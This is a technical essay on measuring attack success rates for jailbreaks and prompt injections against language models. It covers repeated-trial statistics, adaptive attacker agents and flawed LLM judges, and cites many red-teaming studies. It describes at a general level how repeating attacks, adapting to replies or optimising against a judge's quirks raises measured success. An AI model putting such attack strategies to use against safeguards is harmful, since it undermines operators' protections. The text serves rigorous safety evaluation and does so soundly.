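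Recurring contests would suit a fairer comparison. Organisers could enter an agent in the same round as the people, with the same interface, feedback, deadline and judges, and publish results for individual experts and the whole field. They would also need to record what software each contestant used. Gray Swan's rules require a person to operate each AI agent under test, but that person may still get help from another model in writing the attack.

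## What an attack success rate estimates

It is unclear what OpenAI's 13% success rate for human attackers means, and the same is true of other success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the jailbreak literature and found that researchers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the code they release. Chouldechova's team uses ideas from social science and medical statistics to work out what a rate means and when two rates can fairly be compared.

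### The probability behind the rate

An ASR describes one set of trials, but an operator usually wants to know about attacks and goals beyond that set. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat the ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. Their probabilistic threat model defines this probability by specifying what counts as success, how goals are distributed and the attack conditions, such as access and budget. For the bookshop, it might be the chance that a customer can get the assistant, within eight turns, to name the murderer in a crime novel picked at random from the shop's stock.

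The same target can have very different attack success rates under different conditions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a test of an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing prompt injection succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed attacks for that model, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used in development. The 11% is relevant to an operator worried about attackers who reuse old attacks, and the 81% to one worried about attackers who study the target.

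The probability also depends on how the researcher combines several trials on one goal. Suppose the bookshop's engineer tries three methods of getting the model to reveal a novel's ending, once each on four novels. A persona works on novels 1 and 2, a translation works on 2 and 3, and an escalating conversation works only on 4. She could report success on 42% of trials (five out of twelve), on 50% of novels for the best single method, or on 100% of novels for the three methods together. The 50% is probably optimistic for other novels, because she picked the best method after seeing the results. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use "Top-1" both for the best single method's success rate and for the rate of success by any method.

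Comparing two attack success rates is meaningful only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If researchers report two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one, nobody can tell which is better, however many patients took part. Valid measurement requires goals that represent the harm in question, a sensible criterion for success, and a judge that applies that criterion correctly. For example, a criterion that counts every reply containing the word "hibiscus" as a success is precise but does not measure safety.

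Comparisons between harm areas are especially risky. If attacks succeed on 60% of goals about hate speech and 30% of goals about fraud, the target may be weaker on hate speech, or the hate speech goals may be easier. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison would be reasonable if both sets of goals came from real users' requests, because the rates would then describe how often the target fails in actual use.

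### At least one success in K trials

Many researchers count a goal as achieved if any of several trials succeeds. If each trial succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the probability that all K trials fail is (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

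If each independent trial has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 37% in 9 trials, 72% in 25 and 95% in 59. An attack that usually fails can therefore be reliable for someone who can easily repeat it. A researcher can also raise the ASR of almost any attack by allowing more trials.

The formula applies only if repeated trials can turn out differently. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that, for one attack, they had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with random sampling switched off, which in effect copied one trial 100 times. They then switched sampling on and repeated the whole experiment. As a check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct replies for each goal by the number of trials. A ratio near 1 suggests that the trials differ, although a filter that always sends the same refusal will lower the ratio even when nothing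 is wrong with the trials.

The value of p must also be measured for a single goal. Suppose one novel's ending leaks in 10% of trials and another's never leaks, for an average of 5%. After 25 trials, the chance of a leak is 93% for the first novel and zero for the second, or 46% on average. Putting the 5% average into the formula gives 72% instead. Averaging p across goals that differ in difficulty always makes the formula overstate the average chance of success over repeated trials.

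CAISI repeated five prompt-injection tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The formula predicts almost 100%. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and some were much easier than others.

VentureBeat reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With an independent 17.8% chance on each attempt, the rate would have reached 99% by the 25th.

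The share of trials that a defence stops can also be a poor guide to how many goals it protects. Zhang and colleagues tested two defences with 100 trials on each of 100 goals. When the target itself checked each request, the defence stopped 99.8% of trials, and the roughly 20 that succeeded were spread over 12 goals. A separate filter stopped only 95.6% of trials, but the roughly 440 that succeeded all fell on 10 goals. The filter let through about 22 times as many trials, yet the number of goals lost differed by only two, which is too small a difference to rank the defences.

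Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for differences between goals. They assume that the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of trials N, this gives:

ASR after N trials ≈ 1 − cN^(−α)

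Here c is a constant that depends on α and β. A low α means that many goals have probabilities close to zero, so the share of unachieved goals falls slowly as trials are added. With α = 0.4, for example, ten times as many trials would reduce that share by about 60%.

Feng and colleagues used 100 trials per goal to predict the ASR at 1,000 trials, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They found that the best attack can depend on the number of trials. Against GPT-4.1-mini, making random changes to the text of a request worked less often than a method called ADV-LLM in a single trial, but had overtaken it by 15 trials. An operator who compared the two using one trial per goal would therefore have chosen the weaker attack for simulating an attacker who keeps trying.

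### Why an agent's trials are not independent

Feng and colleagues assume that repeated trials on the same goal are independent. This is reasonable for repeated sampling, but an adaptive agent uses each reply to decide what to try next. If the bookshop's assistant refuses to discuss endings but will discuss characters, the agent may ask about the gardener next. The earlier reply has changed the chance of success, so there is no single p to put into the formula.

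OpenAI measured how much an attacker gains by adapting. The same attacker model made a set number of queries either independently or in sequence, seeing each result before making the next query. The sequential attacker achieved more goals, and its advantage grew with the number of queries, so a forecast based on independent trials would have underestimated its success.

In other campaigns, later trials add few successes. The Italian institute AI4I (2026), which red-teamed Anthropic's Fable and Opus models, found that adaptive attacks usually succeeded within the first one or two refinements. The attacker may settle on an approach and keep rewording it. But independent trials can produce the same pattern, because the easy goals succeed early and leave only hard ones for later trials. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs to compare the attacker with one that has the same budget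 but can't see earlier results, as in OpenAI's test.

For an adaptive agent, the whole attack run is a better unit. If the agent starts each run on a goal with no memory of the others, p can be the probability that a run succeeds and K the number of runs. But even the runs are dependent if the agent learns from one to the next, as AutoRedTeamer and DTAP-Red do.

### One result against the best of 392

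Repeated trials can also determine which attack appears better. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported ASRs against Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG.

For GCG, Huang and colleagues optimised a suffix for 500 steps and took one reply per goal. For Generation Exploitation, they varied the settings that control how the target chooses its words, took eight replies at each of 49 settings (392 per goal), and had a scoring model choose the best one for the judge. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent replies would succeed 98% of the time. The two ASRs therefore can't show which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 chances, using suffixes from its 500 steps.

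They then tested whether the settings themselves mattered, taking 49 replies to each of 100 requests at every setting. With the 13B model, the average success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with temperature.

Higher temperatures changed how success was distributed across requests, which the average did not show. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which makes at least one success much more likely over 49 replies. The settings therefore helped an attacker who could try many times but made little difference to one who could try only once. With the smaller 7B model, the success rate for a single reply rose more clearly.

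### Repeating the plain request

A new jailbreak should have to outperform repeated attempts with the unmodified request. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 trials per goal, but for their baseline they sent each unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study had an ASR of 88%, with a margin of four points, and most of the others were below 60%.

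The studies used different judges, so comparing their rates doesn't prove that repetition works nearly as well as the best jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most replies but did not test this. Some of the requests were also barely harmful, which probably raised both rates. A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, and a customer with only a chat window can't set it.

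Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and newer models may resist repeated attempts better. In Ye and colleagues' tests, plain requests sent once to several OpenAI models succeeded at most 4% of the time. So the 83% is a poor guide to current models, but it shows that a single plain request is too weak a baseline for an attack with 50 trials.

A researcher who tries an attack K times should also send the plain request K times as a baseline, with the same judge and settings. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a stronger baseline called Best-of-N, which makes a random change to the request each time. In an agent-driven campaign, either baseline would help show how much of the success came from the agent's decisions rather than from the number of trials.

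### How units change the GPT-Red results

In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports an ASR of 84% against GPT-5.1 and a failure rate of just 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is tempting to conclude that the newer model is 1,680 times as secure, which OpenAI does not claim. But the two figures differ in almost every respect:

| | 84% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Scenarios | Attempts |
| Target | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
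| Attack | Indirect prompt injection, through third-party content | Direct prompt injection, in a chat message |
| Source of goals | OpenAI's copy of the public competition | OpenAI's held-out environments |

Comparisons with fewer differences also show large improvements, but far smaller than a factor of 1,680. OpenAI found that the success rate of one fixed collection of fake-reasoning attacks fell from 94.8% against GPT-5.1 to 4.1% against GPT-5.6, a factor of about 23. On its hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, OpenAI reports one-sixth as many failures as its best production model had four months earlier.

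OpenAI also uses "attack success rate" for different measures in the same paper. In the test of sequential queries, it is the share of goals with at least one successful attack, while in the main results for GPT-5.6 it is an average across attempts. For GPT-Red, an "attempt" could mean each query to the target or only the final attack.

A low success rate per attempt is compatible with almost any number of vulnerable goals. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts at each of 2,000 goals, and 0.05% of all attempts succeed, giving 1,000 successes. The attacker has achieved 50% of the goals if each success is on a different goal, but only 0.05% if all are on the same goal.

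In the competition that OpenAI copied, Dziemian and colleagues report that 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, but that people broke 13 of its 37 scenarios, or 35%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded and people broke all 37. Gemini therefore looks 17 times as vulnerable by attempts but less than three times as vulnerable by scenarios. The rate per attempt is more relevant to a company whose assistant reads emails from many scammers who each try once, while the share of scenarios broken is more relevant to a company that expects one persistent attacker.

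### How many independent samples there are

Trials on the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, because an easy goal is easy every time. They therefore reveal less about other goals than the same number of trials on different goals would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that allows for this. With trials grouped by goal, the clustered standard error is:

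√[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, which treats all n trials as independent. Each result s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and s̄ is the average result. The sum covers every ordered pair of different trials on the same goal. If trials on the same goal tend to have the same result, the sum is positive and the resulting standard error is larger than SE.

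Suppose a campaign runs 50 trials on each of 20 goals, and 30% of the 1,000 trials succeed. If the trials are independent, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points. But if every trial on six of the goals succeeds and every trial on the other 14 fails, the campaign has only 20 independent observations, and the margin is about 20 points.

Dziemian and colleagues report an attack success rate of 4.82% for assistants that use tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is so narrow that it appears to have been calculated as if every attempt were independent, but a small group of contestants made most of the attempts and often reused their own attacks. A new competition with different people and scenarios could easily produce a rate outside the interval.

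Goals can also form clusters, for example when the same person wrote them or the same policy document inspired them. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that clustered standard errors tend to be too small with few clusters, and that many benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources. No calculation can show how much sources differ when there is only one, just as the bookshop's engineer can't learn how much novels differ by attacking one novel a thousand times.

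*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formula for confidence intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. The formula is particularly misleading when every attack fails, because it then gives a margin of error of zero. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts at prompt injection in a constrained coding environment. Even if those attempts were independent, an attack with a true success rate of 1.5% would fail 200 times in a row about 5% of the time.

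When the budget is limited, adding goals is often more useful than adding trials per goal. In a simulation with 159 goals, Feng and colleagues estimated the parameters of their model almost as accurately with 50 trials per goal as with 1,000. The remaining uncertainty came mostly from the number of goals.

### What a usable report states

An operator needs seven pieces of information to interpret an ASR. The table shows how the bookshop's engineer might report a larger, imaginary campaign.

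| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | The assistant revealed the murderer in 18 of 40 novels (45%) and in 60 of 400 attack runs (15%) |
| Attempts | Ten runs per novel, each with up to eight messages |
| Budget | $60 of model use, including the agent's preparation; the agent saw only the assistant's replies and kept no memory between runs |
| Stopping rule | Each run stopped at the first success or after eight messages; the agent completed all ten runs for every novel |
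| Goal source | 40 novels drawn at random from the 900 crime titles in stock |
| Baseline | Asking the plain question 80 times per novel revealed the murderer in 9 of 40 novels |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the share of novels: 31% to 60%, counting each novel as one sample |

The budget should include preparation because an attacker may, like AutoDAN-Turbo, do much of its searching before the measured trials begin.

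The stopping rule can greatly change the success rate per trial, even when the assistant is equally vulnerable. Suppose one novel's ending leaks in half of all trials and another's never leaks. If the agent makes 50 trials on each, about 25% of trials will succeed. If it instead moves on from a novel after the first success, it will make about two trials on the first novel and still make 50 on the second, and only about 2% will succeed.

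It also helps to keep a record of every trial, so that other people can calculate the rate in the unit they need. Zhang and colleagues give an exact formula for trials whose order doesn't matter. If k of the M recorded trials on a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N includes at least one success is:

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N trials from M. With 5 successes in 100 trials, a selection of 25 has a 77% chance of including at least one. This is slightly higher than the 72% from the earlier formula because the selection can't include the same trial twice. The calculation doesn't work for an adaptive agent because its later trials depend on its earlier ones. The record should therefore also preserve the order of the trials and show where each run began.

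A poor comparison may be impossible to correct without detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case studies because the existing logs did not contain enough information.

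## How judges create false successes

An attack success rate can be wrong even when a report states its unit, budget and uncertainty, because the judge decides what counts as a success. When a judge counts failed attacks as successes, these false successes inflate the rate, and a long search can find many of them.

### Recall, false positives and precision

To measure a judge's errors, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels. Suppose the bookshop's engineer reads 100 of the assistant's replies and finds that 20 reveal the murderer. Her judge counts 24 replies as successes: 16 of the 20 real ones, and 8 in which the assistant revealed nothing. She can calculate three rates:

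- *Recall*, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. Here it is 16 out of 20, or 80%.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that the judge counts as successes. Here it is 8 out of 80, or 10%.
- *Precision* is the share of the judge's successes that are real. Here it is 16 out of 24, or 67%.

A judge's precision also depends on how often the attacks succeed. If the engineer improves the assistant until only 20 replies in 1,000 reveal the murderer, the same judge will count 16 real successes and 98 false ones, and its precision will fall to 14%. A precision figure from one campaign can therefore be badly wrong for the next.

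A judge can have high accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, and still report many false successes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on 330 replies, of which 73 were real successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, was right 85.5% of the time, but its precision was only 64.7%. Mu's figures imply that it identified 55 of the real successes and added 30 false ones. It would report an ASR of 26%, close to the true 22%, because the false successes more than made up for the 18 real ones it missed. That might be good enough for an operator who only wanted the rate, but an operator who read the 85 reported successes would find that more than a third were false.

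### From error rates to the success rate

Suppose attacks really succeed in a share *a* of trials. The judge counts some of those successes and also some of the failures, which make up the remaining 1 − a. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore give the ASR that a campaign should expect to report as:

Expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The two kinds of error pull in opposite directions. If FNR is the false negative rate, the share of real successes that the judge misses, the expected ASR differs from the true rate by:

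Bias = FPR − (FPR + FNR) × a

When attacks rarely succeed, the judge sees many failed attacks that it can miscount as successes and few successes that it can miss, so the measured attack success rate (ASR) is too high. It tends to be too low when attacks usually succeed. If no attack on a target succeeds, the measured ASR will equal the judge's false positive rate, so false successes are a particular problem for well-defended targets.

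The oldest kind of automated judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts a reply as a success if it finds none. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares a keyword judge with GPT-4 on 100 replies that three experts had labelled. Both judges missed 13.2% of the real successes, but the keyword judge counted 53.2% of the failed attacks as successes, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4. These rates imply a true attack success rate of 38%, which GPT-4 would measure as 36% and the keyword judge as 66%.

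A judge can also make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet the expected ASR is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge has a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second:

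- First system: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- Second system: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

The judge makes as many mistakes on the first system as on the second, but most of its mistakes on the first are missed successes and most on the second are false successes. Using the same judge for both systems is therefore not enough to make the comparison fair.

Judges' error rates vary in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for harm. Attacks that append a string of nonsense may also have inflated success rates, because they can make the target hallucinate, and common judges sometimes count hallucinated replies as successes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.6% on replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro and less than 3% on replies from every other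 target. The rate was 7.6% for chemical threats and below 3% for every other harm area.

### A margin of error that leaves out the bias

*ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that holds long conversations with the target, stores tactics that worked and, after a failure, returns to an earlier promising point. It achieved 70.6% of its goals on average, as judged by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. To check the judge, two doctoral students labelled 279 conversations, and the researchers measured a false positive rate of 9.6% and a false negative rate of 14.8%. They rounded these up to 12% and 15% and concluded that the error in their attack success rate was about 2.5 percentage points either way.

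With those rates, the bias is 0.12 − 0.27a. It stays within 2.5 points only when the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. To find the true rate behind a reported 70.6%, we can solve the formula for a:

a = (0.706 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.15) = 0.80

Rahman and colleagues set up the same calculation but report an answer of 0.70, with a range of 68% to 73%. The 2.5 points match half the width of that range. If their error rates are right, the judge understated the ASR by about ten points. The unrounded rates give almost the same result, 81%.

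The corrected figure isn't trustworthy either, because the researchers measured the judge's errors on whether a reply violated the policy at all, but counted an attack as successful only if the judge called the violation severe. The students often disagreed about severity, and the researchers did not resolve those disagreements.

Rahman and colleagues also argue that their comparisons are safe because every gap between methods exceeds 2.5 points. The smallest gap is ATTCK-R's 3.4-point lead over a rival method, X-Teaming. If the judge had the same error rates on both methods, the true lead would be 4.7 points. But if its recall were about four points higher on ATTCK-R's conversations than on X-Teaming's, that difference alone could produce the lead. The researchers say that all methods used the same judge configuration, but also that they kept X-Teaming's own GPT-4o verifier and converted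 its scores, so it is unclear which model judged X-Teaming's successes.

### How a search collects false successes

A judge that rarely makes mistakes can still produce many false successes when a goal counts as achieved after any one trial is scored as a success. Suppose the judge has a false positive rate of 2% and the target never does what the attacker wants. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 40% in 25 trials and 87% in 100. A campaign that ran 25 trials on each of 100 goals would report about 40 goals as achieved, all of them scored artefacts. Missed successes don't build up in the same way, because an attack that works can often succeed again on a later trial.

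A check on single replies can make a judge look more reliable than it is over a whole search, because each attempt is another chance for a false success. In *RedDarwin* (2026), a study of attacks that evolve over many queries, the judge agreed with two human annotators on 95% and 96% of 100 sampled replies. But it counted 47% of the replies as successes, while the annotators counted 42% and 45%. These figures imply false positive rates of 8.6% against the first annotator and 5.5% against the second. In ten independent trials on a goal the target never fulfils, those rates would produce at least one false success 59% or 43% of the time. The real risk may be lower, since many failed trials end in plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

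Rahman and colleagues argue that a multi-turn attack is fairly robust to judge errors, and estimate that about 95% of their reported successes are genuine. They assume a 5% chance that the judge wrongly declares a severe violation, but in effect they apply it to only one turn. The judge can score up to 24 turns per goal, in three attempts of eight turns each, and one severe verdict ends the search. If the judge's errors were independent, a goal the target never fulfilled would have a 71% chance of being counted as a success over 24 turns.

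That figure can't be right either, because ATTCK-R's reported ASR against Llama 3.1 8B was only 45%. The judge's false verdicts must be rarer than 5% or concentrated in certain conversations. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that misclassifies one conversation may misclassify others with a similar structure. Neither calculation is enough to determine how many of the reported successes are false.

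Timm and colleagues used a counting rule that makes false successes much less likely. They tested 1,500 combinations of jailbreak techniques, first on eight goals in each harm area. Combinations that succeeded on at least half moved on to 24 different goals, and those that passed that stage moved on to the full set of 72. A combination counted as a "universal jailbreak" only if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 goals (75%). The judge had a false positive rate of 2.3%, so it would almost never produce that many false successes unless its errors were closely related.

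This rule misses some jailbreaks that work. The judge missed 23.6% of real successes, so by the formula a combination would have to work on about 98% of the goals for its expected score to reach 75%. The 63 universal jailbreaks that a random search found for Grok 4.5 are therefore probably an undercount, and Timm and colleagues say that their testing may have found more jailbreaks than the judge recognised.

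The 98% figure is rough. For two-thirds of the replies used to check the judge, the researchers chose equal numbers that it had and had not counted as successes, which can distort both error rates. They also rechecked human labels only when those labels disagreed with the judge's, which could raise the measured agreement but not lower it.

### When the judge guides the search

The false successes so far have been accidents, but when the judge's score also guides the search, the attacker can move towards replies that the judge misreads. Suppose the bookshop's judge gives high scores whenever the assistant names a suspect confidently. TAP would keep the prompts that led it to do so and build on them. After a few rounds, the assistant might name the butler as the culprit in every conversation, and the search would be better at fooling the judge but no closer to obtaining the ending.

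ATTCK-R could carry such a mistake from one goal to the next. Its attacker receives the judge's verdict after every turn, and after a success, a language model extracts new tactics from the conversation for later use. A false success could therefore add to the library a tactic that only fools the judge. Rahman and colleagues recognise that a wrong verdict mid-conversation can change what the attacker does next. They suggest measuring this effect by repeating the attacks with a different judge or having people review whole conversations, but they did neither.

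The evidence that attacks exploit judges in this way is suggestive. A March 2026 audit of judges followed several attacks as they refined their prompts and found that human ratings of the replies' harmfulness stayed largely flat. The auditors suggest that the attacks may have been optimising for quirks of the judge. But the judges' scores did not rise consistently either, so some of the attacks may not have improved at eliciting harmful replies or at fooling the judge.

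Using a separate judge for the final score should help if it makes different mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this when they repeated the experiment in which a model picks the best of many replies. The ASR was only modestly higher when the final judge also did the picking than when a separate scoring model did it. That gap may understate the problem, because the original researchers had trained both models in the same way on similar data, so the two probably shared many blind spots. In Dreadnode's case study, one model both wrote the attacks and judged them, so the attacker and the judge had all the same blind spots.

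### Two audits of the same classifier

Two audits from 2026 reached very different conclusions about the HarmBench classifier, which Yuan and colleagues used to score their evolved attacks. In June, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that the classifier agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 90.1% of 596 replies. A March audit that Gao cites found that this classifier and several other judges often did little better than chance.

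The March auditors collected 6,642 human-verified labels for replies from four open-weight models. For their main test, they selected 2,746 replies so that half were harmful for every combination of target and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the attacker sent plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on replies from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

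Changing the threshold for success would not have helped much. The auditors measured how well another judge, JailJudge, ranked harmful replies above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On replies from Llama, JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

These errors could also change which attack looked best. When the auditors multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, several success rates dropped sharply. In one comparison, Best-of-N went from first place to last. Best-of-N makes many random changes to each request, so the judge has many chances to make a mistake.

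Differences between the test sets probably explain much of the disagreement between the audits. Gao used a set that HarmBench's developers had built to validate this classifier. Some targets refuse nearly everything and some attacks nearly always work, so a judge can usually score well without telling difficult cases apart. The March auditors removed that advantage. Their annotators may also have defined harm differently from the definition the classifier had learned. In Mu's comparison, the classifier correctly labelled 88.3% of 400 replies from a third source, and the best judge, JADES, correctly labelled 92.3%. This is evidence that near-chance accuracy is not typical, although the JADES team also created that set of replies.

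The targets and judges in the March audit were also older open models, so it is weak evidence about the judges that well-funded campaigns use now. Timm and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini score each reply for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful content, and counted a success only when all three scores passed. These verdicts matched human labels on 89% of 600 replies, and most of the errors were missed successes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with 85% precision and 69% recall against one annotator on a sample weighted towards difficult replies.

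### Judges that miss most of the harm

Gao also tested three small chat models as judges, each with a short prompt asking whether the reply complied with the harmful request. The classifier caught almost all the harmful replies but also flagged a fair number of harmless ones. The chat models rarely made that mistake, but they missed many harmful replies. Gao's figures imply that people labelled about 270 of the 596 replies harmful, so an ideal judge would give an ASR of 45%. The last two columns are calculated from Gao's precision and recall.

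| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported ASR | Reported ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 3% |

Gao did not tune the prompts, so better wording might have raised the recall. But the style of a reply also seemed to influence the models too much. When Gao added a one-sentence refusal to the start of replies that the judges had correctly called harmful, the models reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, though the harmful text was still there. The classifier reversed 0.4% of its verdicts.

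Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found a similar problem and traced it to particular attacks. Eight judges sorted the same 900 replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish, and the share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of a second set of 900 replies as compliance, yet its labels matched those of the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of the set, because most of the replies were refusals that any judge could recognise.

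The instructions described an evasion as a reply that retreats into fiction or general education without harmful detail. Some of the attacks asked for harmful detail inside a story. In the first set, the reference judge labeled 26 replies to these attacks as compliant, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labeled none of them that way. An operator using either model as the judge would conclude that storytelling attacks never work. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often a judge used each label, since a judge that labels hundreds of replies as evasions and almost none as compliant needs checking. This costs nothing and requires no human labels.

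The larger judges gave much closer results, but they may still have missed some harm. On a sample from the first set, people found compliance in 27.1% of replies after weighting, while the reference judge found it in 16.5%. The human figure is imprecise because the weighted sample had an effective size of only about 59 independent replies.

### What a correction can repair

Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, as the March auditors did. This works well for the HarmBench classifier, whose 53% becomes 44%, close to the true 45%. But it takes Phi-3.5-mini from 36% to 29%, further from the truth. Multiplying by precision removes the false successes and leaves the real ones that the judge found:

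ASR × precision = TPR × a

The corrected rate equals the true rate only if the judge's recall is 100%. If recall is 17%, the corrected rate is at most 17% of the true rate, however precise the judge is. Gao acknowledges that the correction doesn't fix low recall.

Reducing a success rate by the judge's share of false successes is also unsuitable when the rate counts goals. Suppose half of a judge's successes are false, and a search recorded five successes on one goal. If the errors were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one success was real, so halving the goal's contribution to the rate would correct far too much. The March auditors found that collecting several apparent successes for each goal, instead of stopping at the first, made their evaluations more reliable.

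A fuller correction uses both error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the formula for the expected ASR:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval. The correction needs a judge that can tell successes from failures, because it divides by the difference between recall and the false positive rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when that difference is small. For Qwen2.5-3B the difference is about five points, so a one-point change in the reported ASR would move the corrected rate by about 19 points.

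Reusing error rates from an earlier campaign also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on the new target. The alternative is to label some replies from the current campaign. The PPI++ method starts with the success rate in that labelled sample, then adds part of the difference between the judge's rate for the whole campaign and its rate for the sample. Suppose the bookshop's engineer found a true rate of 20% in her 100 replies, and the judge's rate was 24% for those replies and 26% for the whole campaign. Adding half the difference would give an estimate of 21%. PPI++ sets the size of the adjustment to make the estimate as precise as possible.

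Any of these corrections can make the success rate more accurate, but someone has to examine the replies to find out which recorded successes are false.

### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

A common way to reduce errors is to use several judges and take the majority verdict. If three judges each had a false positive rate of 10% and erred independently, the majority would wrongly count 2.8% of failed attempts as successes. If they all made the same mistakes, the rate would stay at 10%.

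The March audit indicates that judges share many of their mistakes. On some goals, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. The auditors also measured each judge's accuracy on the replies that all the other judges had got wrong. If the errors were independent, each judge's accuracy should have stayed at its usual level, but one judge's fell from 54% to 17% and another's from 59% to 30%.

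Stronger judge models can share errors too. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) presents an attack that draws out long, scholarly replies. Every judge tested reported more successes than human evaluators did, although the researchers had thought judges might overlook harm in such text. The excess was 25 percentage points for replies from GPT-5 and 15 for replies from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The judges agreed strongly with one another, so adding more of them would not have exposed the error.

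Running the same judge several times has similar limits. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the main judge scored each reply five times. Where its verdicts were split, the human annotator agreed with its overall verdict no more often than chance. Where the judges were unanimous, the annotator agreed 79% of the time. A split verdict is therefore a good reason for a person to review the reply, but an operator who reviews only split verdicts will miss the errors on which the judges agree.

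Human annotators also disagree about which replies are harmful. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), a GPT-5-mini judge agreed with one annotator on 82% of 288 replies and with the other on 81%, while the annotators agreed with each other on only 76%. The researchers take this as evidence that the judge is reliable. It may equally mean that the criterion for harm was too vague for any judge to match both annotators. The bookshop's engineer can judge replies more easily because she can look up who the murderer is.

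## What a count of findings counts

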